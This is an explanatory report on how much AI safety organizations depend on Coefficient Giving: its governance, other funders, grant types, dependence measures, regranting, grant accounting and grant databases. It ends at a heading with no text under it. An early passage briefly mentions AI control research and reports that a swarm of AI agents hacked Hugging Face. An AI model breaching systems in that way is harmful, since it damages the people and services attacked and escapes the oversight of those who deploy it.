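# How much AI safety organizations depend on Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy

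## What is Coefficient Giving, and what does it mean to depend on one funder?

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is a philanthropic funder and adviser that recommends grants in about a dozen fields, from malaria to farm animal welfare. One is AI safety, the attempt to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Coefficient Giving is by far the biggest funder in that field, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of the field's donors from the grant platform Manifund. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook. Coefficient Giving's *Who We Are* puts its total funding since 2014, across all fields, at over $7 billion.

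Many AI safety organizations rely on Coefficient Giving for part of their income, and at least one relies on it for all of its income. What they could lose depends on who controls the money, what form the grants take and who else could fund them.

### What AI safety organizations do

Some do technical research. Redwood Research, a nonprofit lab, works on what it calls AI control, which means running a model so that the safety measures hold even if the model tries to get round them. In July 2026, a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two main outside groups to analyse the breach (Smith, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, 2026). Epoch AI collects public data on how fast AI models are improving and how much computing power goes into them.

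Governance and policy groups work on rules and institutions. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University tracks AI investment and the semiconductor trade for policymakers. The think tank RAND has studied how to stop thieves from copying a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

Field-building groups bring people into AI safety. MATS pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors. BlueDot Impact runs online courses and had trained more than 4,500 professionals by October 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). Coefficient Giving has supported all the organizations named here.

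### Why most of them live on grants

Little of this work has a paying customer. If Redwood publishes a better way to contain a misbehaving model, every AI company can use it, whether or not it paid. Competition further weakens companies' incentive to pay. As Coefficient Giving (2025) argued when it announced its new name, a company benefits from a more capable model immediately, while the risks are uncertain and distant and fall mostly on other people.

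AI companies could pay outside groups to check their models, but a checker who depends on the company's fees has a conflict of interest. Governments could also pay, and the United States and Britain both have public AI safety institutes. But Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that such institutes have struggled to keep staff. He also said that work like Redwood's "clearly would not" exist without philanthropy. Berger is not a neutral source on this, since his organization gave Redwood $36 million in November 2025.

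Some AI safety groups can get money from investors or government instead. Theorem, which builds tools to check that AI-written code is correct, began as a research nonprofit and is now a startup backed by the investor Y Combinator. Two US government agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, run a joint programme called AI Forge that offers university teams about $1.5 million for a year's work on controlling and understanding AI systems. Such funding is easier to get with a product or a university post, which independent nonprofits that publish their findings for free usually lack.

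### Who decides and who pays

Tuna and Moskovitz started Good Ventures in 2011. Instead of hiring foundation staff, they joined with GiveWell, a charity evaluator, in a project that became Open Philanthropy. It separated from GiveWell in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Good Ventures still has no staff of its own, according to *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with Tuna by Stanford University's philanthropy centre, Stanford PACS. Coefficient Giving describes its role as "outsourced foundation staff".

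A grant starts when a Coefficient Giving employee investigates a group and recommends a sum. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one other person, according to Coefficient Giving's September 2026 post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Coefficient Giving LLC, the company that employs the grantmakers, makes no grants itself, so the money comes from a legally separate body. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists several: a public charity called Coefficient Giving Advisors, the Good Ventures Foundation, the Coefficient Giving Action Fund, and donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose owners recommend where the money goes.

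Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures are less separate than they appear on the chart. Tuna chairs the board of Coefficient Giving LLC, and Moskovitz sits on it with Berger and GiveWell's co-founder Elie Hassenfeld. Tuna also chairs the Good Ventures Foundation. Good Ventures' *Governance* lists only two other board members, Moskovitz and Divesh Makan of the investment firm ICONIQ Capital. The couple therefore has a say in Coefficient Giving's advice and holds two of the three seats on the board of the foundation that provides the money.

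Good Ventures sometimes declines to fund work that Coefficient Giving's staff favour. One example from Coefficient Giving is conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy but may not suit Good Ventures. Such a group may need another donor even if the grantmakers support it.

Coefficient Giving also advises other donors. In October 2025 these included more than 20 individuals who gave significant sums to AI safety, and by May 2026 the number had grown to "dozens", according to Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Across all its fields, donors other than Good Ventures supplied about 15% of the money in 2024, by Open Philanthropy's estimate. In 2025 they supplied roughly a fifth, based on the figures in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) (over $200 million of a total of over $1 billion).

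Outside donors' share of the AI money was probably smaller. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported in November 2025 that outside donors had given more than $300 million on Coefficient Giving's advice, mostly to global health. So most of Coefficient Giving's money for AI safety still comes from Good Ventures. Outside donors in this field tend to make their own gifts instead of paying into a common pool, so a group could have five such donors who all take advice from Coefficient Giving.

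### What changed with the name

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), many outsiders had treated the old name as a synonym for Good Ventures, and the leadership wanted to show that it was open to other donors. The old name was also a problem because journalists confused it with OpenAI and some applicants mistook it for the Open Society Foundations.

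The main practical change was that its internal programmes became funds that outside donors can join. Most of the AI work now belongs to the Navigating Transformative AI Fund. Coefficient Giving explained on the Effective Altruism Forum that the old programme for training and community work was split between that fund and the Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund, although the team and its work stayed the same. Each fund now has its own list of grants instead of sharing one central database, so anyone adding up the AI money has to check more than one list.

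For a group that already had a grant, little else was different. The staff were the same, and Good Ventures planned to give more.

### The other main funders

Most of the remaining philanthropic money for AI safety moves through seven other bodies, going by the estimates that Manifund has gathered.

- The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) runs grant rounds in which independent assessors advise the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz as well.
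- Longview Philanthropy's *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future* describes an adviser to major donors that also runs its own funds, including one for frontier AI.
- Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit whose earlier names include Polaris Ventures, funds work on the misuse of AI, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them.
- The Astralis Foundation pools money from more than a dozen donors for work in Europe and Asia, and takes none from major AI companies or their employees.
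- The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), which the former BlackRock portfolio manager JueYan Zhang founded in 2023, makes fast grants from several donors' money to fill urgent gaps.
- Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, pays mainly for academic research.
- The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has a programme for "AI resilience", but by 1 November 2026 it had published no list of that programme's grants.

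These funders are not always alternatives to Moskovitz and Tuna. Moskovitz put up $29.03 million of the $63.13 million that SFF's assessors recommended in the main round of 2026. A list of an organization's funders would not show this change. For example, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among the research group's principal supporters in 2025, when Tallinn was SFF's only funder. In SFF's 2026 round, the assessors recommended up to $875,000 for FAR.AI, including $771,000 from Moskovitz.

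Longview Philanthropy told prospective clients in 2025 that it looks for projects that the largest donors are unlikely to fund in full, or that would benefit from a wider range of donors. It too received early operating support from Coefficient Giving.

### Kinds of grant

General support is money that an organization can spend as it sees fit, such as on salaries, rent or a new programme. In 2025, Coefficient Giving awarded BlueDot $25.6 million in general support over three years. A project grant pays for one piece of work. For example, Schmidt Sciences gave three researchers at Ohio State University $500,000 for AI safety research, according to the university's *Event Recap*. Professors normally keep their jobs when a project grant to their university ends, even if the project stops, but a small nonprofit that loses its general support may be unable to pay its staff.

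Multi-year grants give an organization time to plan. In 2026 Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood. Such grants also make the accounts harder to read, because the amount promised (the commitment) can differ from the amount paid so far (the disbursement). Spread evenly, Epoch's grant comes to about $23 million a year, but a list of new grants would show $68 million in the first year and nothing in the next two.

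In its 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) introduced matching pledges, which pay out only as other donors give. They made up about $9.7 million of the $34.33 million in its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. SFF wanted to push groups towards a wider set of donors, but a group that fails to find other donors also loses the pledge.

In regranting, a donor gives money to a fund or a person, known as a regrantor, who chooses where it goes next. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* reports that four regrantors gave a combined $143,000 in August 2023 to start Timaeus, an AI safety research group. BlueDot now makes grants as well. In September 2026 it took over Coefficient Giving's programme for people moving into AI safety careers, along with a grant to support it. Someone with a career grant from BlueDot may therefore be living partly on Coefficient Giving's money without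 ever dealing with it. This indirect exposure often does not appear in a recipient's own accounts.

### Three different questions

Reliance on Coefficient Giving can mean any of three things: its field share, the percentage of all AI safety funding that it supplies; a dependence ratio, the percentage of one organization's income that it supplies; or whether that organization would survive without it. These measures can differ widely, as they do for Resolution, a new research organization led by Geoffrey Irving.

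In July 2026, Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* named Coefficient Giving as the organization's sole initial funder, which would make Resolution's dependence ratio 100%. The ratio doesn't measure Coefficient Giving's field share, meaning its share of all the money in the field. If the same $160 million had gone to eighty groups and made up a fifth of each one's income, Coefficient Giving's field share would be the same, but none of the eighty would depend on it for most of their budget.

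A ratio of 100% also doesn't mean that Resolution is the group closest to closing. Its grant consists of a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on its hiring and its need for computing power. If Coefficient Giving made no new grants but kept its existing promises, Resolution could still spend the base while it looked for other donors, which it plans to do anyway. A small training group that gets 40% of its income from Coefficient Giving would have a far lower ratio, but if it had two months of savings and was waiting for a renewal, it could close within months.

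Whether a funding shortfall threatens an organization's survival depends on its runway, the time it can keep going on its reserves, promised grants and other income. A shortfall is an existential funding gap if it would close the organization, or end its main programme, before other money could plausibly arrive. How soon that money could arrive depends partly on other funders. Coefficient Giving's Luke Muehlhauser remarked, in the discussion under its May 2026 appeal for grantmakers, that money from other sources was scarcer than its own.

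Funders and grantees can limit dependence in advance. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures cap their support for GiveWell's operations at 20% of its operating expenses. Coefficient Giving says many of the leading AI safety grantees also want only a minority of their funding to come from any single source, so a dollar from another donor can let them accept about a dollar more from Good Ventures. If that donor leaves, a group that keeps to its limit must also take less from Good Ventures. Its budget can then shrink by twice the original loss, even though the share that comes from Good Ventures stays the same.

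## How is dependence on one funder calculated?

An organization's dependence ratio is the money it received from one funder over some period divided by all the money it received in that period. For example, a group that received $10 million, including $4 million from Coefficient Giving, had a dependence ratio of 40%.

The amount counted as Coefficient Giving funding should include payments from every legal entity that acts on its recommendations. It is less clear whether to count gifts from outside donors who took its advice. Suppose a group has an income of $10 million, including $4 million from Good Ventures and $1 million from such a donor. The group would lose 40% of its income if Good Ventures stopped giving, and could lose 50% if Coefficient Giving's staff stopped recommending it.

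The denominator is the organization's income, but people often quote shares of spending instead, as with the 20% cap on support for GiveWell's operations. If a group took in $10 million, including $4 million from one funder, and spent only $5 million, the funder's share would be 40% of income but 80% of spending. The gap can be this wide for young organizations that are building reserves.

The calculation also depends on what counts as the organization. A research centre might get 90% of its money from one funder while its university gets less than 1% from the same funder. The centre's ratio is the useful one because the centre might not survive losing that money, even though the university would.

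### From one organization to the whole field

A funder's field share always equals the average dependence ratio of the organizations in the field, weighted by income. To see why, call an organization's income Y, the funder's contribution to it F, and the income of the whole field T. The organization's dependence ratio is F/Y and its weight in the average is Y/T. Multiply the two and Y cancels:

(Y/T) × (F/Y) = F/T

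The average of F/T across all organizations, weighted by each organization's income, equals the funder's total giving divided by the field's total income, which is the funder's field share. This is true however the funder distributes its money, as long as both calculations cover the same organizations and the same income.

Suppose a field has ten organizations, each with an income of $10 million, and one funder gives them $70 million in total. The funder's field share is 70% whether it gives each organization $7 million, making each 70% dependent, or provides the entire income of seven organizations and gives the other three nothing.

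The number of organizations in danger depends on how the funder divided its money. If it paid for seven entire budgets and then left, seven organizations would have no income and three would lose nothing. If it had spread its money evenly, each of the ten would have $3 million left, and all of them would have to close unless that was enough to keep a smaller version running.

The weighting matters when organizations differ in size. Suppose the same $100 million field consists of one organization with $55 million and nine with $5 million each. The funder fully funds the large one and divides $15 million equally among the rest. Its share of the field is still 70%, but each small organization gets 33% of its money from the funder. The plain average of the ten ratios, which a survey of the organizations' directors would produce, is 40%.

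A funder's share of the whole field's income determines the minimum amount that goes to heavily dependent organizations. In the $100 million field, $30 million comes from other donors. Organizations that get at most half their income from the big funder can have a combined income of no more than $60 million, because at least half of it must come from that $30 million. At least $40 million therefore goes to organizations that are more than half dependent. In general, if the funder provides a share S of the field's income and the limit on its share of an organization's income is L, organizations above the limit receive at least (S − L)/(1 − L) of the field's income.

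Open Philanthropy sometimes aimed for something like the even pattern, in which every grantee's dependence ratio equals the funder's share of the field. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky described "fair share" calculations. Staff estimated how much money in the field could plausibly support an organization and worked out Open Philanthropy's share of that money, often about two thirds. Open Philanthropy then paid that share of the organization's budget. But Karnofsky said that it sometimes supplied 95% of a budget.

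### Does a large field share make diversification impossible?

In late 2024 a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum used the identity to argue that most organizations in effective altruism could not diversify their funding. Many AI safety groups grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good.

The argument began with what the movement's funders gave in 2023. Open Philanthropy gave $691 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund $33 million, Polaris Ventures (now Macroscopic) about $15 million, individual donors together about $15 million, EA Funds $14 million, and two smaller sources together about $10 million. Open Philanthropy supplied 89% of the $778 million total, so the average organization, weighted by income, had to get about 89% of its funding from it.

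The contributor then concluded that a group's ability to find a mixture of donors depends on its size. A group with a budget under $500,000 could do it, because it hardly moves the average, but for one with more than $5 million it was close to impossible. Members who took well-paid jobs in order to donate might together raise $25 million to $50 million a year, far too little to change the result. The contributor therefore recommended that most organizations accept their dependence, spend somewhat less and look for new donors over the long term.

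If the 89% figure is right, so is the conclusion about the movement as a whole, because the formula above implies that organizations that were more than half dependent received at least 78% of the income.

The conclusion about large organizations is too strong. Other funders had about $87 million in total. An organization with a $10 million budget needed $5 million of that to reduce Open Philanthropy's share of its funding to 50%. The other funders could have done this for 17 such organizations if every other group got all its money from Open Philanthropy. Any one of the large organizations could therefore have diversified, but only with money that another group might have used to do the same.

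A more serious objection is that the list counts money from selected funders, whereas the identity uses the income of organizations. The contributor left out the $318 million that GiveWell directed, partly because many of its donors have no connection with effective altruism and partly to avoid counting Open Philanthropy's gifts to GiveWell twice. But Open Philanthropy's $691 million included its own giving to global health, so the calculation counted that money while leaving out most other donors' giving to the same cause. Including GiveWell lowers Open Philanthropy's share from 89% to 63%, but it also counts some gifts twice, so the true share among these funders lies between those figures.

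The list left out all other income, including donations from unlisted funders, government grants, fees and investment income. One reader replied that they worked for an organization whose staff were nearly all effective altruists and whose main donor was not on any such list. The contributor answered, correctly, that adding another funder the size of the Survival and Flourishing Fund would only lower the share to about 85%. The list would have to be missing about $604 million for the share to fall to 50%.

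Some of Open Philanthropy's grantees were universities and large charities with plenty of other income. If a professor receives $1 million from Open Philanthropy and nothing from any other funder on the list, the calculation counts the professor's university as a $1 million organization that depends entirely on Open Philanthropy. The contributor conceded in the discussion that an ideal analysis would have added up what organizations received.

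The 89% is Open Philanthropy's share of the giving by one set of funders. It is close to an average dependence ratio only if those funders supply nearly all of an organization's income, which is plausible for a small AI safety training group but not true of a university. The figure also includes giving to work on malaria and farm animals, so it can't be used as a field share for AI safety.

### How concentrated is one organization's income?

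The dependence ratio doesn't show how the rest of an organization's income is divided. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists devised to measure concentration in trade and industry, includes every source. It is the sum of the squared shares of income from each funder, with shares expressed as fractions. The index is 1 for a single funder and 1/N for N equal funders, so ten equal funders give 0.1. The Nonprofit Open Data Collective describes the same range for markets, where the shares belong to competing nonprofits and 1 means a monopoly.

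Two groups that each get 60% of their income from Coefficient Giving can have different index scores. If one gets the other 40% from a single foundation, its index is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. If the other has forty donors who each give 1%, its index is 0.36 + 0.004, or about 0.36. The group with the lower score is not always safer. If Coefficient Giving stopped funding both groups, a foundation that already provides 40% might be able to cover the gap, but forty small donors probably could not.

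The index also doesn't depend on who the funders are. A group with 70% from Schmidt Sciences and 30% from Coefficient Giving scores 0.58, higher than both of the others, although it relies on Coefficient Giving half as much as they do. A study of one funder can therefore use the index to supplement the dependence ratio, but not to replace it.

Published research on nonprofits offers little help here, because it usually applies the index to types of income rather than to individual funders. *The Adoption and Use of the Hirschman–Herfindahl Index in Nonprofit Research* (Chikoto, Ling and Neely, 2016) shows how much the score can change with the way income is grouped. In its example, one organization has income streams of $1, $49 and $50, and another has $25, $25 and $50. Both score 0.50 if the first two streams are combined, but they score 0.49 and 0.375 if all three are counted separately.

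Many studies count only three types of income: contributions, earned income and investment income. An AI safety group funded entirely by grants then scores 1 whether it has one funder or twenty. Bridgespan (2025), a consultancy for nonprofits, found that most small and midsize American nonprofits rely mainly on one category of income. Those nonprofits could still have many donors.

There is also no good evidence that a low score by income type brings stability. Chikoto and colleagues used tax data on 103,701 American nonprofits and sorted their income into three, four, seven or thirteen types. Across the whole sample, diversification had no significant association with how far an organization's revenue strayed from its expected level, however many types they used. With seven or thirteen types, the more diversified nonprofits grew more slowly over five years. These results don't show what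 happens when an organization loses a funder that provides 60% of its budget, because the data don't identify funders and the researchers measured changes in revenue, not closures.

### Money that arrives through another funder

Some of Coefficient Giving's money reaches organizations through regrantors. An organization's indirect dependence through a regrantor is the share of its income that comes from the regrantor, multiplied by the share of the regrantor's income that comes from Coefficient Giving. Suppose a group gets 30% of its income directly from Coefficient Giving and 20% from a regrantor that gets 40% of its own income from Coefficient Giving. The group's indirect dependence is 20% × 40% = 8%, so its total dependence is 38%.

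Money can also pass through more than one intermediary. If the regrantor gets a further 25% of its money from another fund that Coefficient Giving supports entirely, the regrantor's own exposure is 65%. The group's indirect share is then 13% and its total is 43%. In general, a group's total exposure is its direct share plus, for each regrantor, the share of the group's income that the regrantor provides multiplied by the regrantor's own total exposure.

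The 38% is based on the assumption that every dollar the regrantor pays out comes from the same mix of donors. If Coefficient Giving left, the regrantor might protect this group with other donors' money, and the group would lose only the 30% of its funding that it receives directly. The regrantor might also close, in which case the group would lose 50%. Multiplying the shares gives a reasonable middle estimate when nobody knows which would happen.

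A regrantor's mix of funders can change quickly. In August 2023 EA Funds, which makes mostly small grants from pooled donations, announced that Open Philanthropy would match gifts to two of its funds. For six months Open Philanthropy would add $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million per fund. It would therefore supply two thirds of the combined money. A researcher who got 30% of their income from that money would indirectly get 20% of their income from Open Philanthropy.

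One of the two was the Long-Term Future Fund, which supported AI safety work. Until then, most of its money had come from other donors, so Coefficient Giving's share was less than half. For a researcher who got the same 30% of their funding from the fund, that earlier share would put indirect exposure to Coefficient Giving below 15%. The correct calculation uses Coefficient Giving's share of the money that paid for the particular grant.

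The match also linked the two sources of money, since the fund would lose three dollars for each dollar that another donor withheld. Open Philanthropy had also paid all of EA Funds' operating costs over the previous year. Multiplication leaves out that kind of support because salaries for the regrantor's staff never reach a grantee, but without those staff the fund could not have paid out other donors' money either.

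When records show who paid for each grant, they measure dependence more accurately than a funder's average share of a pool. Moskovitz supplied 46% of the money in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round of 2026. Applying that percentage to the $875,000 that the assessors recommended for FAR.AI would attribute about $402,000 to him, but the actual figure was $771,000, or 88%.

To count as publicly supported under US tax law, a charity generally has to get enough of its income from a broad range of sources. The IRS's *Notice 2017-73* (2017) explains that one donor's gifts normally count as public support only up to 2% of the charity's total support, and that related donors are treated as one person. The limit doesn't apply to a gift from another public charity unless the original donor earmarked it for the recipient.

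Some donors had been using donor-advised funds to get round the limit, because the payments then come from the public charities that hold the accounts. The tax authorities were therefore considering a rule that would attribute the money to whoever had put it in the account. It makes sense to treat Coefficient Giving the same way and add together payments from Good Ventures and the couple's donor-advised funds. If Coefficient Giving gives a regrantor money for one named group, all of that money counts towards the group's dependence on Coefficient Giving, whatever the regrantor's usual mix of funders.

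Regranting also inflates totals for the field. If Coefficient Giving gives $10 million to a regrantor, which passes all of it to five small groups, the six organizations report a combined income of $20 million, even though only $10 million entered the field. Anyone using the weighted-average identity should therefore count regranted money only once, where the final recipients spend it.

### Grants that last several years

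Suppose an organization wins a three-year, $9 million grant from Coefficient Giving and receives $3 million a year from other donors. It plans to spend the grant evenly, so Coefficient Giving pays for half of its work each year. But if the organization records the whole grant as revenue when it arrives, Coefficient Giving's share of annual revenue is 75% in the first year and zero in the next two.

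| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other income | $3M | $3M | $3M | $9M |
| Grant, booked at once | $9M | $0 | $0 | $9M |
| Ratio, booked at once | 75% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Grant, spread evenly | $3M | $3M | $3M | $9M |
| Ratio, spread evenly | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Someone who looked only at the second year would conclude that the organization did not depend on Coefficient Giving at all.

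American nonprofits often have to book grants this way. FASB's *Accounting Standards Update No. 2018-08* (2018), part of the US accounting standards, requires a recipient to recognize an unconditional grant immediately and a conditional grant only once its conditions are met. A grant is conditional if the recipient must overcome a barrier, such as reaching a measurable target, and the donor can keep the money or take it back if the recipient fails. If Coefficient Giving kept the grant the same size but made the second and third payments conditional on hiring targets, and the organization met each target on time, its books would show $3 million a year from the grant and a steady 50% dependence.

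FASB lists a requirement to find matching donations as an example of a barrier, so the Survival and Flourishing Fund's matching pledges would not normally count as income when the fund announces them.

The ratio also depends on the charity's accounting method. According to the IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements*, a charity that keeps its accounts on a cash basis reports each payment of a three-year pledge in the year it arrives. A charity on an accrual basis, which records income when it gains the right to it, may report the value of the whole pledge in the first year. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule A (Form 990)* (2025), that value is the present value, which discounts payments due later. At a rate of 5%, three yearly payments of $3 million starting immediately have a present value of $8.58 million. Discounting lowers the first-year ratio in the example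 only from 75% to 74%, so it matters much less than the timing.

One remedy is to divide the total received from the funder over several years by the organization's total income over the same years. Here that gives $9 million out of $18 million, or 50%. Averaging the three annual ratios (75%, 0% and 0%) gives 25%, which is wrong because it gives a year with $3 million of income the same weight as a year with $12 million.

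Averaging over several years needs only annual totals, and it has an official precedent. The IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements* explains that the public support tests for American charities cover five years. But an average reacts slowly to changes in funding. Suppose the organization received $3 million a year from other sources for five years, and Coefficient Giving began giving it $9 million a year in the fifth. Its current ratio would be 75%, but its five-year ratio would be 37.5%. AI safety groups have often grown that fast, and a long average makes them look less dependent than they have become. It also makes a group that has recently found other donors look more dependent than it now is.

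The alternative is to spread each grant over the years in which the organization will use it. In *How Can I Explain the Bottom-Line Budget Impact of Multi-Year Grants?* (2021), the website Nonprofit Accounting Basics recommends such a schedule to directors whose boards are alarmed by a deficit in the year after a large grant. The schedule has to follow the organization's financial year. A three-year grant can affect five sets of accounts if it is approved in the first year and spent from the middle of the second to the middle of the fifth. The $9 million would then appear over the five years as nothing, $1.5 million, $3 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. Accounting rules don't allow these adjustments in the official accounts, so an outsider usually has to make them from the grant's dates.

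Tax law also lets a charity leave out some very large gifts. The Tax Adviser gives the example of a $100 million donation that qualifies as an "unusual grant". The charity excludes it from both parts of the calculation, and its public support percentage stays near its previous level. That may be fair to a charity that would otherwise fail the test because of one gift. But this method is useless for measuring dependence, because it would remove the $9 million and give a ratio of zero in all three years.

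Spreading each grant over the period it covers is the better method when the dates are available, because it shows how much of this year's work the funder is paying for. It also shows when the money runs out, which is needed to estimate runway. Pooled averages are a reasonable substitute when only annual totals are available.

An analyst has to use the same method for every funder. Suppose the organization's other $9 million was also a three-year grant, from a different foundation. If the analyst spreads Coefficient Giving's grant over three years but counts all of the other one in the first year, the ratio is 25% in year one and 100% in years two and three. The organization would seem to have lost its other funder while it was still spending that funder's money.

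## Where do the figures come from, and what do they leave out?

A dependence ratio divides one funder's payments to an organization by the organization's total income, and the two figures usually come from different sources. Funders publish lists of their grants, often within months. Recipients report their total income to tax authorities or charity regulators, often a year or more later and usually without naming donors. Several websites combine these records, but they include only what someone has published or estimated.

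### Coefficient Giving's lists

Coefficient Giving publicly lists the "vast majority" of each fund's grants, according to its *Our Process for Publishing Grants*. Entries usually appear within a few months, though staff sometimes wait for the recipient to announce the grant first. In rare cases, they leave a grant out because publicity could endanger the recipient or weaken its work, especially in sensitive political or legal settings. These omissions probably affect policy groups more than research labs.

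A grant entry's date and amount don't show when the money arrives. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI*, which copies one entry, lists a grant of $28,675,000 dated September 2025. The grant's description says the money covers three years, which averages about $9.6 million a year. Coefficient Giving stopped writing summaries for most grants around mid-2025, so readers often have to get the length of a newer grant from the recipient or a blog post.

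The grant lists also don't always make clear who paid. Open Philanthropy described its old database as a list of grants and investments it had "recommended", and the payer could be Good Ventures, a donor-advised fund or an outside donor. The lists are therefore a better guide to how much organizations rely on Coefficient Giving's recommendations than to how much they rely on Good Ventures' money.

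Two funds hold most of the AI safety grants. Manifund added up their lists in autumn 2026:

| Fund | 2025 | 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|
| Navigating Transformative AI | 189 grants, $324.3M | 75 grants, $240.6M |
| Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities | 43 grants, $85.0M | 13 grants, $46.3M |

Manifund found that three large grants from 2026 were missing from Coefficient Giving's lists: $160 million to Resolution, more than $70 million to Redwood Research, and $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman establish an institute. They total at least $240 million, about as much as everything on the main AI fund's list for the year. Coefficient Giving also said that it had committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in August 2026, more than both funds had listed for the year so far. The lists made its AI giving appear to be slowing down, when it was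 on track to more than double.

The 2025 list also looks incomplete. Coefficient Giving says it committed $351 million that year to the same three kinds of work, $26.7 million more than the main AI fund's list shows. That difference is not a reliable measure of what is missing, because the two figures don't cover quite the same grants. The main fund also pays for AI policy, which would make the real gap larger, but some field-building grants are on the other fund's list, which would make it smaller.

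Old entries also change. In the summer of 2026, Manifund counted 226 grants worth $400 million for 2025. By November the count had risen to 232 grants worth $409 million. In late September the Opportunities Fund's total for 2025 fell from $97 million to about $85 million, and Manifund inferred that staff had changed the dates or categories of some grants. It helps to save a dated copy of these lists when using them.

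Searching by category can miss grants for AI safety. In January 2025 Open Philanthropy gave about $1.04 million to ARENA, a programme that trains engineers for AI safety work. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* shows that the funder filed this grant under general work on catastrophic risks, not AI. Counting everything in the general category would overstate AI safety funding, because the category also includes grants that have little to do with AI. The best way to find one organization's grants is to search for its name in every fund.

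Investments in companies are harder to trace. Coefficient Giving said in October 2026 that when it and Good Ventures invest in AI and biosecurity companies, they donate all their shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default. A database sorted by final recipient could therefore count an investment in an AI safety company as money for malaria. According to the charity's website, Coefficient Giving expects such investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

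### The Survival and Flourishing Fund and EA Funds

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) publishes recommendations, which can differ greatly from payments. When SFF announced its 2025 round, it had paid only $6.15 million, or 18% of the total. The rest was matching pledges and unpaid grants.

One SFF recommendation was $756,000 for the Centre for the Governance of AI, of which $696,000 was a matching pledge that paid 25 cents for each dollar from other donors. To collect the full match, the centre had to raise about $2.8 million from those donors by 30 September 2026. If it had raised nothing, it would have received $60,000, less than a tenth of the amount in the table.

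SFF can also withdraw a recommendation. In October 2026, it withdrew one for the researcher John Wentworth three days after publishing it, because of his public statements. The published total for that round fell from $64.58 million to $63.13 million in about two weeks.

SFF's tables are unusually helpful because they name both the project and the charity that receives the money. Many small projects have no legal status of their own and use a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives and manages money for them. In 2025, eight of SFF's recommendations went wholly or partly through one sponsor, Ashgro. An old Open Philanthropy entry copied by Longterm Wiki lists $100,000 for AI Impacts, a research project, paid through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Counting that money as support for the institute would overstate the institute's dependence and understate that of AI Impacts.

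EA Funds records payouts, which are closer to recipients' income. Its database, announced in *EA Funds has a Public Grants Database* (calebp, 2022), gives the fund, project, recipient and amount paid for each grant. An archived copy of EA Funds' *Grants Database* from April 2026 lists 1,591 grants from 2017 to 2025.

The database includes only public grants. EA Funds made public reports optional in November 2021, after several people said they had not applied because they didn't want one. Among recipients of grants that its Long-Term Future Fund made between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 asked not to have a public report. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues put those grants at $1.41 million. The fund paid out $12.16 million in that period.

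Manifund compared the database with EA Funds' payout chart and found that about 123 of this fund's grants were missing from the database, worth $4.9 million of the fund's $35.5 million total. The missing grants average about $40,000, so their absence mostly affects the figures for individuals and very small groups. Some private grants may not appear in EA Funds' totals either. According to *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees* (abergal and Jonas_, 2021), managers who were uncomfortable making a grant privately with the fund's money might ask to pass the application to a private donor.

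### Websites that combine the lists

Vipul Naik's Donations List Website is one of the older compilations, and newer ones still use its data. At Naik's request, Manifund warns that the data is preliminary and not completely vetted.

The EA Grants Database, which Foerster (2026) launched in February, collects the grants that major effective altruism funders publish. Early users noticed that it had no Coefficient Giving grants after September 2025, although the funder's website listed some. They also noticed that its smallest grants looked like errors in reading the data. Foerster fixed both problems within days, but the database still can't include grants that the funder hasn't published.

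The most comprehensive compilation of AI safety funding is Manifund's Trace. When it launched in August 2026, it listed more than 4,500 grants to over 1,800 recipients, totaling $2.8 billion. By November it listed more than 4,900 grants, totaling $3.5 billion. Trace combines funders' lists with tax filings and recipients' announcements, so one source can sometimes fill a gap in another.

AI assigns most of Trace's subject labels, and Manifund warns that they may be wrong. Wrong labels could distort a total of all AI safety funding, but they matter less for a search by recipient, which doesn't need them.

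Lump estimates are a bigger problem for measuring dependence. If a funder doesn't publish its grants, Manifund may enter a best guess for its total giving. For example, Trace records $47 million in giving by the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund but itemises only 9% of it. The other $43 million or so can count towards a field total, but Trace doesn't show which organizations received it. An analyst who adds up only itemised grants will therefore undercount those organizations' income from other donors and overstate their dependence on Coefficient Giving.

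Estimates can also change substantially within months. In summer 2026 Manifund expected Longview Philanthropy to give $350 million to AI safety that year, because a total on Longview's website had risen by $177 million in six months. By November the estimate had fallen to $200 million, based on Longview's hiring materials.

### American tax filings

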